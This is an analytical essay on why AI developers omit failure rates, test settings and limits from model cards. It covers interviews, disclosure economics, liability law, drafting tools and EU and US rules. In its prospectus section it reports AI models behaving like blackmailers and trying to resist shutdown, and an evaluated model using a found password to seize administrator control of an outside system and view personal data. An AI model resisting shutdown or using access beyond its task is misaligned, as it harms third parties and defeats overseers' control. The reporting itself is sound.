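Some developers admitted they could report more. One, at a startup that sells small, efficient models, thought it was technically possible to measure bias and hallucinations. His company hadn't done so because speed and efficiency were easier to market: "We are first to focus on efficiency".

The researcher who had called bias too hard to measure also asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Better tests would address the difficulty but not the reluctance, so he might use them or find another reason not to publish the results. People can sincerely hold both views, but interviewers will hear more about difficulty because it is the more respectable reason. Admissions of reluctance are therefore more convincing than their number suggests.

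Participants also worried about copyright. One had trained a model on copyrighted material and feared legal trouble if he distributed the dataset. Developers in this position may publish the size of a dataset and withhold details that could reveal a violation. Others saw data as a commercial asset. The developer of text-to-image models feared that a competitor could use a published dataset to build a rival product, and another participant needed a vice president's approval to release one.

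These are understandable reasons for keeping a dataset private, but they don't apply to most of the decision-critical items. A competitor who learns that a translation model gets 2% of names and dates wrong in Pashto learns almost nothing about how to build one. When the data is secret, readers can't see which groups or languages are missing from it, so they depend more on published test results.

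Competition also affects how developers report their tests. The participant who worked on foundation models in industry said that some rivals published only the looser of the two scores from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. The strict score counts an instruction as followed only if the model's answer meets it exactly. This is one competitor's account of others, but the omission it describes would be easy to fix, since the rivals would only need to score the same answers again.

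### Leaving it to someone else

Many developers may work on a generative model in turn, and each can expect someone else to do the reporting. One participant who fine-tuned models acknowledged that his might treat men and women differently, but he saw no need to test for this because both the dataset and the original model were public. He thought others might have checked: "there might be people who are doing it for specific things."

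Outside evaluations of a model might exist, but evaluators concentrate on popular models, and two participants' models had fewer than 100 downloads a month. A public training dataset doesn't establish that a model is safe either, because even harmless examples can weaken its safeguards.

Other developers leave testing to whoever deploys the model. The developer of efficient models advised users in his card to test quality again in their own application. His company ran extensive tests on the tasks its paying customers cared about, and ran standard benchmarks on its open models. This division of labour is sensible up to a point, because nobody can test every setting and a customer who commissions a model can describe the setting in advance. But the advice would be more useful if the card also described how the developer ran his own tests, so that users could tell whether a poor result came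 from their data or their set-up.

Fear of liability gives developers another reason to pass responsibility to users. The story-writing developer wanted a licence under which he took no responsibility for what people did with his model, and added, "The documentation doesn't prevent any risk." Documentation may not stop a swindler, but it can reduce the risk when the clinic or the asylum office uses a model. Another participant's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card to tell people that "we just provide the files".

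Practitioners disagree about whether documentation makes them more likely to be blamed. Some of the 17 open-source developers suspected that describing appropriate uses might make them responsible for inappropriate ones. An engineer in the 2020 study hoped instead that good records would let colleagues work with data without fearing a disciplinary hearing over one mistake. He was thinking of blame inside a company, while the open-source developers were thinking of claims from strangers, so both may be right about their own position.

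### Time, rewards and lost knowledge

Tang and colleagues present uncertainty as the defining problem for generative models, whereas earlier research stressed obstacles within organizations. In interviews for that earlier research, an employee told Heger and colleagues, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." A startup founder described documentation to Chang and Custis as a "luxury", and a startup's chief technology officer said that the board would rather pay for another data scientist than for a risk manager. Some engineers pointed out that documentation didn't count towards promotion.

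*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review of proposals and field studies, also found that practitioners give documentation less priority when their organization offers no clear incentive, and rush it when time is short. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organizations that found documentation was among the biggest challenges in deploying machine learning.

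But lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Of the 11 completed forms that Heger and colleagues analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. The participant who wrote it spent five to six hours on the exercise, but said that answering the questions took only one or two of those hours. The rest was spent finding where the company already recorded the information, which the researchers had also asked for. Other participants spent between 30 minutes and three hours on the whole exercise. One employee is thin evidence, but the detailed answers evidently didn't take days.

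When developers put off documenting a model, facts that someone once knew can become impossible to recover. One participant in Chang and Custis's study had to update the documentation of a model that had changed many times within a few months and whose owner had left the company. Test settings are especially easy to lose this way because a score looks complete without them.

The reasons developers gave in the older and newer interviews differ less than the settings they worked in. The older participants lacked time, but they also didn't always know what to write. They struggled with misuse, with how much detail to give and with questions whose purpose they didn't see. Twelve of the 14 employees in the 2020 study documented data for use inside their own company, where a confused colleague could arrange a meeting. Strangers who download a model can't expect its developer to meet with them.

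### What frontier developers say

Few interviews exist with the people who write frontier system cards. Li and colleagues found industry staff hard to recruit, as have other researchers. They interviewed five people between November 2025 and January 2026, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The study doesn't name their employers, and the interviews were about safety benchmarks, not system cards.

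Their accounts suggest that larger companies often have the evidence that small developers lack. Companies have reason to do internal safety evaluations properly because the results inform consequential decisions. One participant with more than ten years' experience thought that companies often publish safety benchmarks for public relations, since a bad score has no clear consequences. This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the interviews by Reuel and colleagues, in which developers tied social impact reporting to product adoption and regulation.

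Frontier developers also cite security as a reason in their published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a trade-off between letting outsiders check a company's results and protecting information that could be dangerous or valuable. It suggests that companies remove sensitive information that isn't central to the results and share the rest.

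The word "sensitive" can cover working attacks, trade secrets and embarrassing results, and a reader of the finished report can't tell which of these a company has removed. A short note at each omission, such as "we omit two prompts that defeat current safeguards", would let readers see whether the company withheld something dangerous or a weak score, without revealing the details.

### Matching the reasons to the gaps

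No reason accounts for all the missing items, but some fit particular gaps much better than others:

| Reason | Gap it explains best | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot know | How often people will misuse a model they can download, and new forms of misuse | Missing warnings about misuse that lawyers or colleagues already know of |
| Do not know how | Fairness limits, robustness limits, rates of hallucination | Silence at companies with their own evaluation teams |
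| Prefer not to say | Known failures, less flattering scores, tests that a company could run but doesn't | A missing test at a laboratory that wants to run one but doesn't know where to start |
| Not my job | Out-of-scope uses, inherited bias, behaviour after someone modifies the model | Missing details of the developer's own tests |

Missing margins of error fit none of these rows well, since developers already have the figures needed to calculate them and nobody else is better placed to do it. The published accounts of the interviews barely mention them. The most likely explanation is convention, as with the developer who reported only the benchmarks he saw others using.

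Operating conditions belong in two rows of the table. A developer can't know how others will compress or prompt the model, so the customer has to test those conditions. But only the developer knows the conditions of its own test, and none of the 17 interviews contains a good reason for leaving them out.

### The case for short cards

The strongest argument for brief documentation is that readers have limited patience. The participant who found model cards too long preferred to read a summary and experiment. A product manager told Chang and Custis that with too much detail a card "just turns into a wall of documentation and no one's going to read it". Hugging Face's respondents liked a concise card but found two interactive, more elaborate designs overwhelming. If each added paragraph makes readers less likely to reach the important one, a complete card could inform them less than a short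 one. Deployers also have to test the model in their own setting anyway, so they may lose little when a card leaves something out.

Still, readers want a card to exist. "If you don't write one, nobody will use your model," a respondent told Hugging Face. The argument is a good one for cutting optimizer settings or moving them to a linked file. It doesn't favour cutting the decision-critical items, which take up very little space. The story-writing developer could cover all five in an entry like this invented one:

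> This model is for writing short fiction in English, not for factual writing or users under 18. A reader preferred its stories to the original model's in 42 of 60 blind comparisons (70%, ±12 points). We used full precision, default settings and stories under 1,500 words. In longer stories, characters' names changed in 11 of 20 tests. We have not tested other languages or compressed copies, nor have we tested whether the model writes stereotyped characters or whether fine-tuning weakened its refusals.

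The entry is less than a third as long as the median Hugging Face card. It states that it includes no safety evaluation that would need a specialist. A publisher of novels can see immediately that the model may be a poor choice, and a magazine that prints very short stories can go on to test it.

The need for local testing also makes such an entry more valuable, because the entry tells deployers where to begin. If 200 companies each spent two days discovering that the model loses track of names, they would use 400 working days to learn what the developer could have told them in one sentence. Other companies wouldn't think to test long stories, and would hear about the problem from their readers.

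## Whether it pays to stay silent about weaknesses

The developer who asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses assumed that silence is safer. Two economists argued the opposite in 1981. If buyers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, most sellers do better by giving an honest figure than by staying silent. Sanford Grossman made this argument in an article on warranties and disclosure, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied it to a salesman who can choose which facts about a product to reveal.

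### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose three companies each sell one model, and the models fail on 1%, 5% and 20% of requests, respectively. Buyers know the three rates but not which model has which. A model that never failed would earn its developer $100,000, and each percentage point of failures reduces that by $4,000.

| Failure rate | Earnings if published | Earnings if silent and buyers expect the average | Earnings if silent and buyers expect the worst |
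|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $96,000 | $65,300 | $20,000 |
| 5% | $80,000 | $65,300 | $20,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $65,300 | $20,000 |

While no developer publishes, buyers expect a failure rate of 8.7%, the average of the three. The developers of the two better models can earn more by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that the remaining model fails 20% of the time, so its developer earns $20,000 whether or not it publishes.

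The same reasoning works for any number of models. Buyers judge the undocumented ones by their average quality, so the developer of the best one gains by publishing. This lowers the average for the rest and gives the developer of the next-best model a reason to publish, until only the worst model is left undocumented.

The argument assumes that the developer knows its failure rate and can publish it cheaply, and that buyers can check the figure and notice when it is missing.

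### Whether the premises hold for AI models

Many developers don't know their model's failure rate because they never tested it, so a developer who does know can stay silent without standing out. Suppose half of all developers haven't tested their models, and good and bad models are equally likely to be untested. The silent group then includes untested models of every quality, as well as the model whose developer knows that it fails 20% of the time. The average failure rate in that group is 11.5%, so the developer of the bad model earns $54,000 by staying silent, nearly three times what they would get by publishing.

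An untested developer can leave this group by stating that it hasn't run the test. If buyers believe the statement, they expect the ordinary average of 8.7% and pay $65,300. But lying about this has to be risky, or the developer of the bad model will make the same claim.

Publishing a figure that already exists costs almost nothing, but making it credible can be expensive. Suppose a developer has to pay an outside firm $40,000 to confirm its result. If the other developers publish, a silent developer earns $20,000, so the developer of the 5% model does better by paying for confirmation, which leaves it $40,000. If nobody else publishes, a silent developer earns $65,300, more than the $56,000 that even the developer of the best model would keep after paying. The same market could therefore settle into either publishing or silence. This fits the explanation of the developer who left out hallucinations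 because he rarely saw other companies report them.

Buyers can test a downloadable model themselves, but they can rarely repeat the developer's tests. A developer can also mislead without lying, by choosing an easy test. If the model that fails 20% of the time gets only 4% of the questions wrong on an easier test, an accurate card could make it look better than the model that fails 5% of the time. A sceptical buyer would assume an unexplained test was easy, but noticing that the explanation is missing takes some expertise.

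The premise that buyers notice omissions is probably the weakest. In the theory, buyers are waiting for one number, so they notice if it is missing. A reader of a 200-page system card could easily miss that it gives no error rate for Yoruba. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows how much work it takes to find gaps. It reviews Anthropic's disclosures item by item, giving a question, a score and the relevant passage from the Claude 4 system card. A buyer with such a list can see what is missing, but few buyers would draw one up for every model they consider.

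Some omissions also don't suggest bad news, even to a reader who notices them. Readers will naturally suspect that an omitted failure rate is high, but they have no similar reason for suspicion when a developer leaves out the reasoning budget or the numerical precision, because no particular setting would be embarrassing. Under the theory, developers therefore have less reason to publish operating conditions than scores.

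### How people interpret silence in experiments

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. The researchers also asked both players what they believed, which let them distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless choices.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, in both their actions and their stated beliefs. Senders had anticipated this, so keeping quiet was apparently not a mistake.

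In the example of the three models, suppose half of the buyers expect a silent developer's model to have the worst failure rate and half expect the average. The developer of the worst model then earns about $42,700 by staying silent, more than twice what it would earn by publishing. The developer of the 5% model still publishes, because its model is better than average. It would stay silent if buyers didn't think about failures at all, or if an impressive demonstration led them to expect a failure rate of 2%. With that expectation, a silent developer earns $92,000, and the developer of the 5% model would lose $12,000 by publishing.

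Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers got no repeated feedback. Companies that buy models probably get little useful feedback. To learn to distrust silence, a company would have to discover a failure, trace it to the model and remember that the card hadn't covered it. A company that chooses one model a year will rarely do all three, although one that compares dozens might.

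Players in a laboratory aren't professional buyers. A bank with millions of dollars at stake can hire a specialist or ask the developer directly, so the results are probably a better guide to small companies and individual users than to banks. But the game was easier than reading a model card, because receivers knew that the sender had something to disclose.

A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". One simple way to do this is to display the fields a developer left empty, as the review software Coop does.

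### Adding cards to 42 popular models

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether documentation attracts users on Hugging Face. They chose 42 models from 2021 or 2022 that ranked among the 5,000 most downloaded and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

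The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. They did the same for 92 control models, which they picked at random from those that met the same conditions and left alone. Because some models are far more popular than others, they expressed each model's downloads relative to its own earlier average. The estimated effect is the change among the models with new cards minus the change among the controls:

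effect = (after − before, new cards) − (after − before, controls).

They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, with very different results:

| Week of upload | Models given cards | Change in their downloads (95% interval) | Change among controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

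The first batch shows no benefit, since downloads of the control models rose slightly more. In the second, the difference from the controls was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the interval runs from a modest gain to a very large one. Across all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12% on average, before subtracting any change among the controls. The batches differed by 27 points, which is more than chance would likely produce given the intervals.

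Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday doesn't explain the difference well, because it fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The control group is also meant to remove changes that affect every model, though a holiday could still weaken a card's effect by reducing the number of new visitors. The researchers point to the small sample and call for larger randomized studies.

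Even a reliable gain of 29% would not show that admitting weaknesses attracts users. Each new card added all its information at once, and people may have downloaded the models because they could now see what the models did and how to run them. The experiment compared a detailed card with little or no card, so it did not test whether a frank card attracts more users than a flattering one. The employee who wrote the cards also hadn't built the models, so the cards are unlikely to have included private test results that a developer would hesitate to publish.

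Downloads are a poor measure of whether a warning works. If an asylum office reads a card and decides not to use a translation model for interviews, the model loses a download even though the warning worked. A better experiment would give two groups of models identical cards, except that one group's cards would include a section on measured failures, and record who downloads each model, what they use it for and whether they keep using it. The existing result is at least mildly reassuring to developers, because neither batch shows that detailed documentation drives users away.

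### Legal risk from a warning, and from its absence

A developer may also worry about how a warning would look in court. In the earlier example, a clinic gives patients machine-translated dosage instructions that nobody has checked. If the model's card states that the model mistranslates 2% of doses, an injured patient's lawyer can quote the card to show that the developer knew. But if the card didn't mention doses, the lawyer could argue that the developer should have warned the clinic.

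Anthropic takes the second danger seriously. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the company's share prospectus lists product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure to warn among the claims it could face. Anthropic adds that the law has not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service. This matters because a claim over a service usually has to show carelessness, while the maker of a defective product can be liable without it.

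A warning can reduce a developer's legal risk even if it makes each claim harder to defend. Suppose 20 clinics would use the translations unchecked, one patient would be injured at each, and patients would win 30% of their cases against the developer. The developer would expect to lose six cases. If publishing the error rate led 15 of the clinics to start checking, and patients won half of the remaining five cases because the card proved that the developer knew about the errors, it would expect to lose 2.5. In this example, the warning reduces the expected number of lost cases if it persuades more than eight of the 20 clinics to check. The developer's lawyers may still advise against it, because they will see the cases in which someone quotes the card but not the injuries it prevented.

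Staying silent about a weakness protects a developer best when the developer has never tested for it. Once a company has measured the error rate, the figure is in its files, and a court may order the company to hand them over. A developer that understands this might avoid running the test. The law can discourage this by having courts consider what a careful developer would have found out, as well as what this one knew.

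These incentives may partly explain why sentences like "may generate harmful content" are so common. A general disclaimer lets a company point to a warning without creating evidence that it knew about a particular failure.

Public reassurance about safety also carries legal risk. On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages. In a case like this, the company could cite a frank system card as proof of openness, but the states could use the same card to show that it knew of dangers its public statements played down. Few parents would have read the card. A developer can reduce this risk by making its advertising agree with its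 documentation, but removing the stated limitations from the card would not reduce the risk created by the advertising.

A company also can't count on keeping a bad result private. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information similar to a subpoena. According to Almazora, it covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. With such a demand, officials may be able to compare what a company published with what its own tests found. The demand to Anthropic is not a finding of wrongdoing.

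The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A court deciding whether a product was defective has to consider its instructions, how the producer presented it, and its reasonably foreseeable use. A missing warning about a predictable misuse could therefore count against a developer. But a long list of warnings isn't a complete defence, because under the directive's recitals a producer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it probably doesn't cover a hobbyist who uploads a model.

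Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic's prospectus also describes uncertainty over contractual protections and over who is responsible for what an AI agent does. A developer that relies on its terms of service to pass losses to customers is therefore taking a risk too.

### What Anthropic disclosed to investors

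Companies that sell shares to the US public must disclose risks to investors, whereas model documentation is mostly voluntary, so a prospectus is a useful comparison. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the first public version of its prospectus. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. Almazora cites a Reuters report that the section is also longer than in a confidential version the news agency had seen.

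The prospectus and Anthropic's September system card overlap in subject but differ in the kind of information they contain:

| Subject | Prospectus | System card, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown | Anthropic raises its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low |
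| Cybersecurity evaluations | Four models reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours | Incidents in such evaluations made Anthropic less certain about that risk |
| Harm to users | Harmful output could lead to legal claims | The model responded appropriately in 60% (±14) of API conversations about suicide and self-harm |

The disclosure about the cybersecurity evaluations is the most detailed, and Almazora describes the failures as previously undisclosed. An error in testing with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One early model, working on a task it could not complete, found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organization's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had told everyone affected and had found no evidence that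 the models were trying to evade human oversight.

Elsewhere the prospectus discloses risks openly, but in general terms. Anthropic writes that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, and that AI agents may work too fast for human reviewers to follow. Investors can factor these risks into the price they pay for shares. For a hospital choosing a model, however, these passages are only mentions, because they give no failure rate for any task.

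Liability for omissions can make a company's disclosure document very long without making it precise. A shareholder who loses money may sue over a risk that the company left out, so its lawyers will include every risk they can think of. They have much less reason to attach numbers, which could turn out to be wrong.

Investors and the public also care about different things. Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. The prospectus presents this pause as a business risk, because similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead, but a member of the public might well find it reassuring.

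Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot" and treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, as mostly routine. Both views are reasonable, because the filing is much franker than other companies' prospectuses but less frank than Mowshowitz thinks the danger warrants. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it has little on the risks to anyone but investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

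## Whether templates, drafting tools and legal duties get the items written

If developers lose little by staying silent about a weakness, they may need help or pressure before they write about it. A template can remind them to include a section, software can draft the text, and a law can require it. Developers can often identify unsuitable uses just by thinking about them, but the other items depend on someone running a test and recording its settings. A template, tool or law that doesn't lead to a test can get a section filled in without giving readers anything to act on.

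### Reminders while the developer works

Offering a template seems to achieve little by itself. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) sampled 50 popular model cards from Hugging Face, which gives its users a template and training materials. On average, the cards contained about as much information as GitHub documentation that never mentioned model cards, and only one discussed ethics or bias. Developers who had chosen the format themselves covered out-of-scope uses and evaluation results more systematically, though they may have cared more to begin with.

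Bhat and colleagues thought the reminder should come earlier, while the developer is still building the model. They made DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, a program data scientists use to keep code, results and notes together. DocML displays the sections of the 2019 proposal beside the code, explains each one, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections when the user exports the card.

The researchers tested it in a study of 16 people who had each shared at least one model, giving it to eight of them at random. Everyone started with the same code and a poor model card, and had two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose between two models and completed the card for their choice. In the second, they built a new model from the same data and updated the card.

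Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs. The third described the model's sensitive inputs and how deploying it could affect two particular groups. People without the tool wrote mostly about performance, and only one of them edited the section on intended use.

A difference this small could be due to chance. If the three people would have written about ethics with or without the tool, a random split had a 10% chance (8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14) of putting them all in the DocML group. Because of a technical fault, one of the three got the tool only at the end of the second task. Leaving that person out raises the chance to 20%. Bhat and colleagues also acknowledge that a laboratory study can't test reminders well, since they had just told both groups about model cards.

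DocML didn't make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three mismatches between the card and the code, and the DocML group fixed nine in total, while the other group fixed ten. The ethics additions also described things a person could see by looking at the data. None of those that Bhat and colleagues describe is an error rate for a racial group, which a reader would need to judge a fairness limit. A reminder might lead a developer to measure one, but this experiment doesn't show that.

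### Cards drafted by a language model

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write the whole card. They chose 48 popular Hugging Face models whose cards had at least 1,000 words, removed the cards, and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each model's other files, including its paper if there was one. Gemini had to cite a file for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where the files had nothing relevant.

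The first of the researchers' two evaluations measured how close in meaning each draft was to the original card. The average score was 0.9, on a scale where 1 is a near-perfect match. This average is somewhat inflated, because sections that were blank or nearly blank in both versions got some of the highest scores.

They then had two language models check the facts, with a third to settle disagreements. The models found no errors in 26 of the 48 drafts, and one to three faulty sections in each of the others. Most of the errors were mismatches with the cited file, such as a wrong dataset size. But the models had only the files that a draft cited, so they couldn't check whether it had left something out. One of the models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the drafts, and the researchers didn't confirm the findings by hand.

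The blank sections are more informative. This table gives the share of cards with nothing in each section:

| Section | Original cards (48) | Drafts from all files (48) | Drafts without the paper (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training details | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Out-of-scope uses | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Ethical considerations | 27% | 31% | 69% |
| Caveats | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| Results for each factor | 29% | 42% | 88% |
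| Results for combinations of factors | 92% | 85% | 100% |
| How much results vary | 71% | 48% | 96% |

The last column covers only the 26 models that had a paper. The middle column also includes 22 that never had one, so withholding the paper probably made more difference than the table shows.

The bottom row shows that such a tool can fill some gaps. Of the 48 original cards, which are longer than most, 34 had nothing on how much the results vary. Only 23 of the drafts left this out, apparently because Gemini found the information in papers and other files and copied it into the card. This is useful because many readers will open the card and not the paper.

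The same row also shows the tool's limit, since without the paper it could fill in that section for only one model in 26. A drafting tool can only restate tests that someone has run and written up. If the developer of a story-writing model never tested long stories, no file will record that the characters' names start to change. "Insufficient information" can also mean that the developer ran the test and kept the result private, so only the developer can replace that phrase with a figure or with "not tested".

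It is a more serious problem when the tool fills a gap with something plausible. Toma and colleagues also built a tool that moves an existing card into a standard template, and instructed it to add nothing. It still added or misread something in about 10% of sections, most often those on intended users and ethical considerations. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of the ethics section as though it were content. For one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that weren't in the original card.

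Toma and colleagues consider such additions low-risk because they are vague and easy to spot. That may be true for the model's developer, but a buyer has no way to spot them. For the invented company with one doubtful language, a made-up reassurance would be worse than a blank. The company would decline the model and lose nothing if the card didn't mention that language, but would lose $50,000 on average if the reassurance led it to deploy the model.

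An older study, *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), used human ratings to compare cards written by several language models with cards written by people. The best model's cards scored far higher for completeness, 7.28 against 1.92, but about the same for accuracy, 6.56 against 6.66. Each model had to answer the question on bias and risks as a "practical ethicist". Hugging Face recommends someone similar for that section, but a human ethicist can ask for a test before writing it.

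Software that ran the missing tests itself would overcome this limit. But it would then be an evaluation tool, so readers would need to know the test questions and settings it used, as they would for a developer's own tests.

### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for models that anyone can download. The card has a space for out-of-scope uses and a table for the model's responses to harmful requests, whether direct, reworded, framed as role-play, built up over several turns or written as jailbreaks. A sample entry in the table is "Refuses 95% of direct requests". The developer also records the size of the test set and who or what judged the responses.

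The template covers the five decision-critical items unevenly. It is strongest on misuse and resistance to attack, with fields for the success rate of jailbreaks and the effort needed to remove the model's safeguards. It doesn't cover ordinary users who word a question badly. For fairness, it has boxes for the kinds of bias tested and a line for findings, but no rows for separate groups. It includes the model's access to tools but not the system prompt or numerical precision. It has no field for a margin of error, although a reader could calculate one from the size of the test set. If the 95% came from 200 requests, the margin would be 3 percentage points.

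Some of the checkboxes are ambiguous. A developer can tick "Resists role-play jailbreaks" after ten attempts or ten thousand, and an empty box could mean that the model failed or that nobody checked. The list of "known unknowns" is better because a developer can tick a box to state that it has not systematically tested safety in other languages. A company with Yoruba-speaking customers would then know to run its own test.

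The card also has instructions for people who modify a model. They should repeat the safety tests after significant changes and indicate which parts of the old card still apply. In the earlier contract assistant example, the hobbyist who compressed the legal model could keep the history and mark the refusal rates as out of date.

Chae and colleagues' survey of 500 cards is good evidence that such a card is needed, but they report no trial of it. They leave its effect on misuse to future work, and suggest comparing misuse of well and poorly documented models and running experiments with downstream developers. Researchers could first run a smaller trial, giving some developers the safety card and others the usual template, then seeing which cards help readers choose the right model for a task.

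Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a system card that changes after release. Each safety flaw would get its own identifier, as software vulnerabilities already do, so a buyer could look up whether the developer had fixed it. This would help with failures that someone has already found and reported.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to give instructions to whoever deploys it. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind most chatbots. Annex XI lists what their developers must document for the authorities, and Annex XII lists what they must give companies that build on the models.

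California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report. New York's act follows California's closely, so the two share a column in this table.

| Item | EU, Article 13 | EU, Article 53 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope use and foreseeable misuse | Intended purpose; known or foreseeable risks from intended use and from foreseeable misuse | Intended tasks; acceptable use policy | Intended uses; general restrictions on use |
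| Operating conditions | Circumstances that may affect accuracy; input data; human oversight | Related software and hardware; format and maximum size of inputs | Supported languages; types of output |
| Fairness limits | Performance for particular groups, "when appropriate" | Methods for detecting bias in the data, for authorities only | Nothing |
| Robustness limits | The level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect | Adversarial testing, for authorities only, and only for models with systemic risk | Only as part of large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk |
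| Quantified uncertainty | Accuracy and how the provider measured it, but no margin of error | Nothing | Nothing |

Article 13 comes closest to covering all five items. For a tool that summarizes job applications, an employer could reasonably expect the instructions to give separate error rates for foreign and domestic degrees, because these describe the tool's performance for particular groups. But Article 13 isn't in force yet:

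| Documentation | Who receives it | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Organizations that deploy the system | High-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |
| Article 53, Annex XII | Companies that build on the model | General-purpose models, except open-source ones without systemic risk | In force since 2 August 2025 |
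| Article 53, Annex XI | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | The same models | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| SB 53 | The public | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The public | Models above the same threshold | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. One reason, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By then they had published one standard, on quality management. The delay matters especially for uncertainty, because Article 13 requires a level of accuracy but doesn't specify how precisely the provider must measure it, which a standard could specify.

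The duties for general-purpose models went ahead on time. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the AI Office's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Developers can meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a documentation form. Chae and colleagues say the form covers training data, capabilities and limitations, copyright, and intended use and restrictions.

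Developers don't have to publish most of this information. Article 53 requires them to publish only a summary of the training data, although the code encourages them to consider publishing what they put in the form. For the most capable models, developers that sign the code also send the AI Office a report on severe risks, and publish a summary if this is needed to assess or reduce those risks. A hospital comparing two models before it contacts either developer may therefore see no more than it did before the Act.

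There is also a gap between the two EU duties. Mills points out that a company takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on someone else's system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. From December 2027, a small firm that turns a general model into a hiring tool will have to write the Article 13 instructions. The model's developer must help the firm understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but Annex XII does not include error rates for different groups in its minimum contents, so the firm may have to measure them itself.

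None of these duties applies to most of the model cards on Hugging Face. Chae and colleagues explain that a model under a free and open-source licence is generally exempt from the EU's documentation duties, provided its developer also publishes information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, and Chae and colleagues knew of only a few models above it, all closed.

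### How much the state laws make public

The reports that California and New York require are public but can be short. A developer must state what the model is for, which languages it supports and what restrictions apply, and may do so in a system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) puts New York's threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Mistranslated asylum interviews and most fraud fall well below this threshold.

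California's law lets a developer remove trade secrets or dangerous details from a report, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. A reader can then tell a withheld attack method from a topic that the developer never covered.

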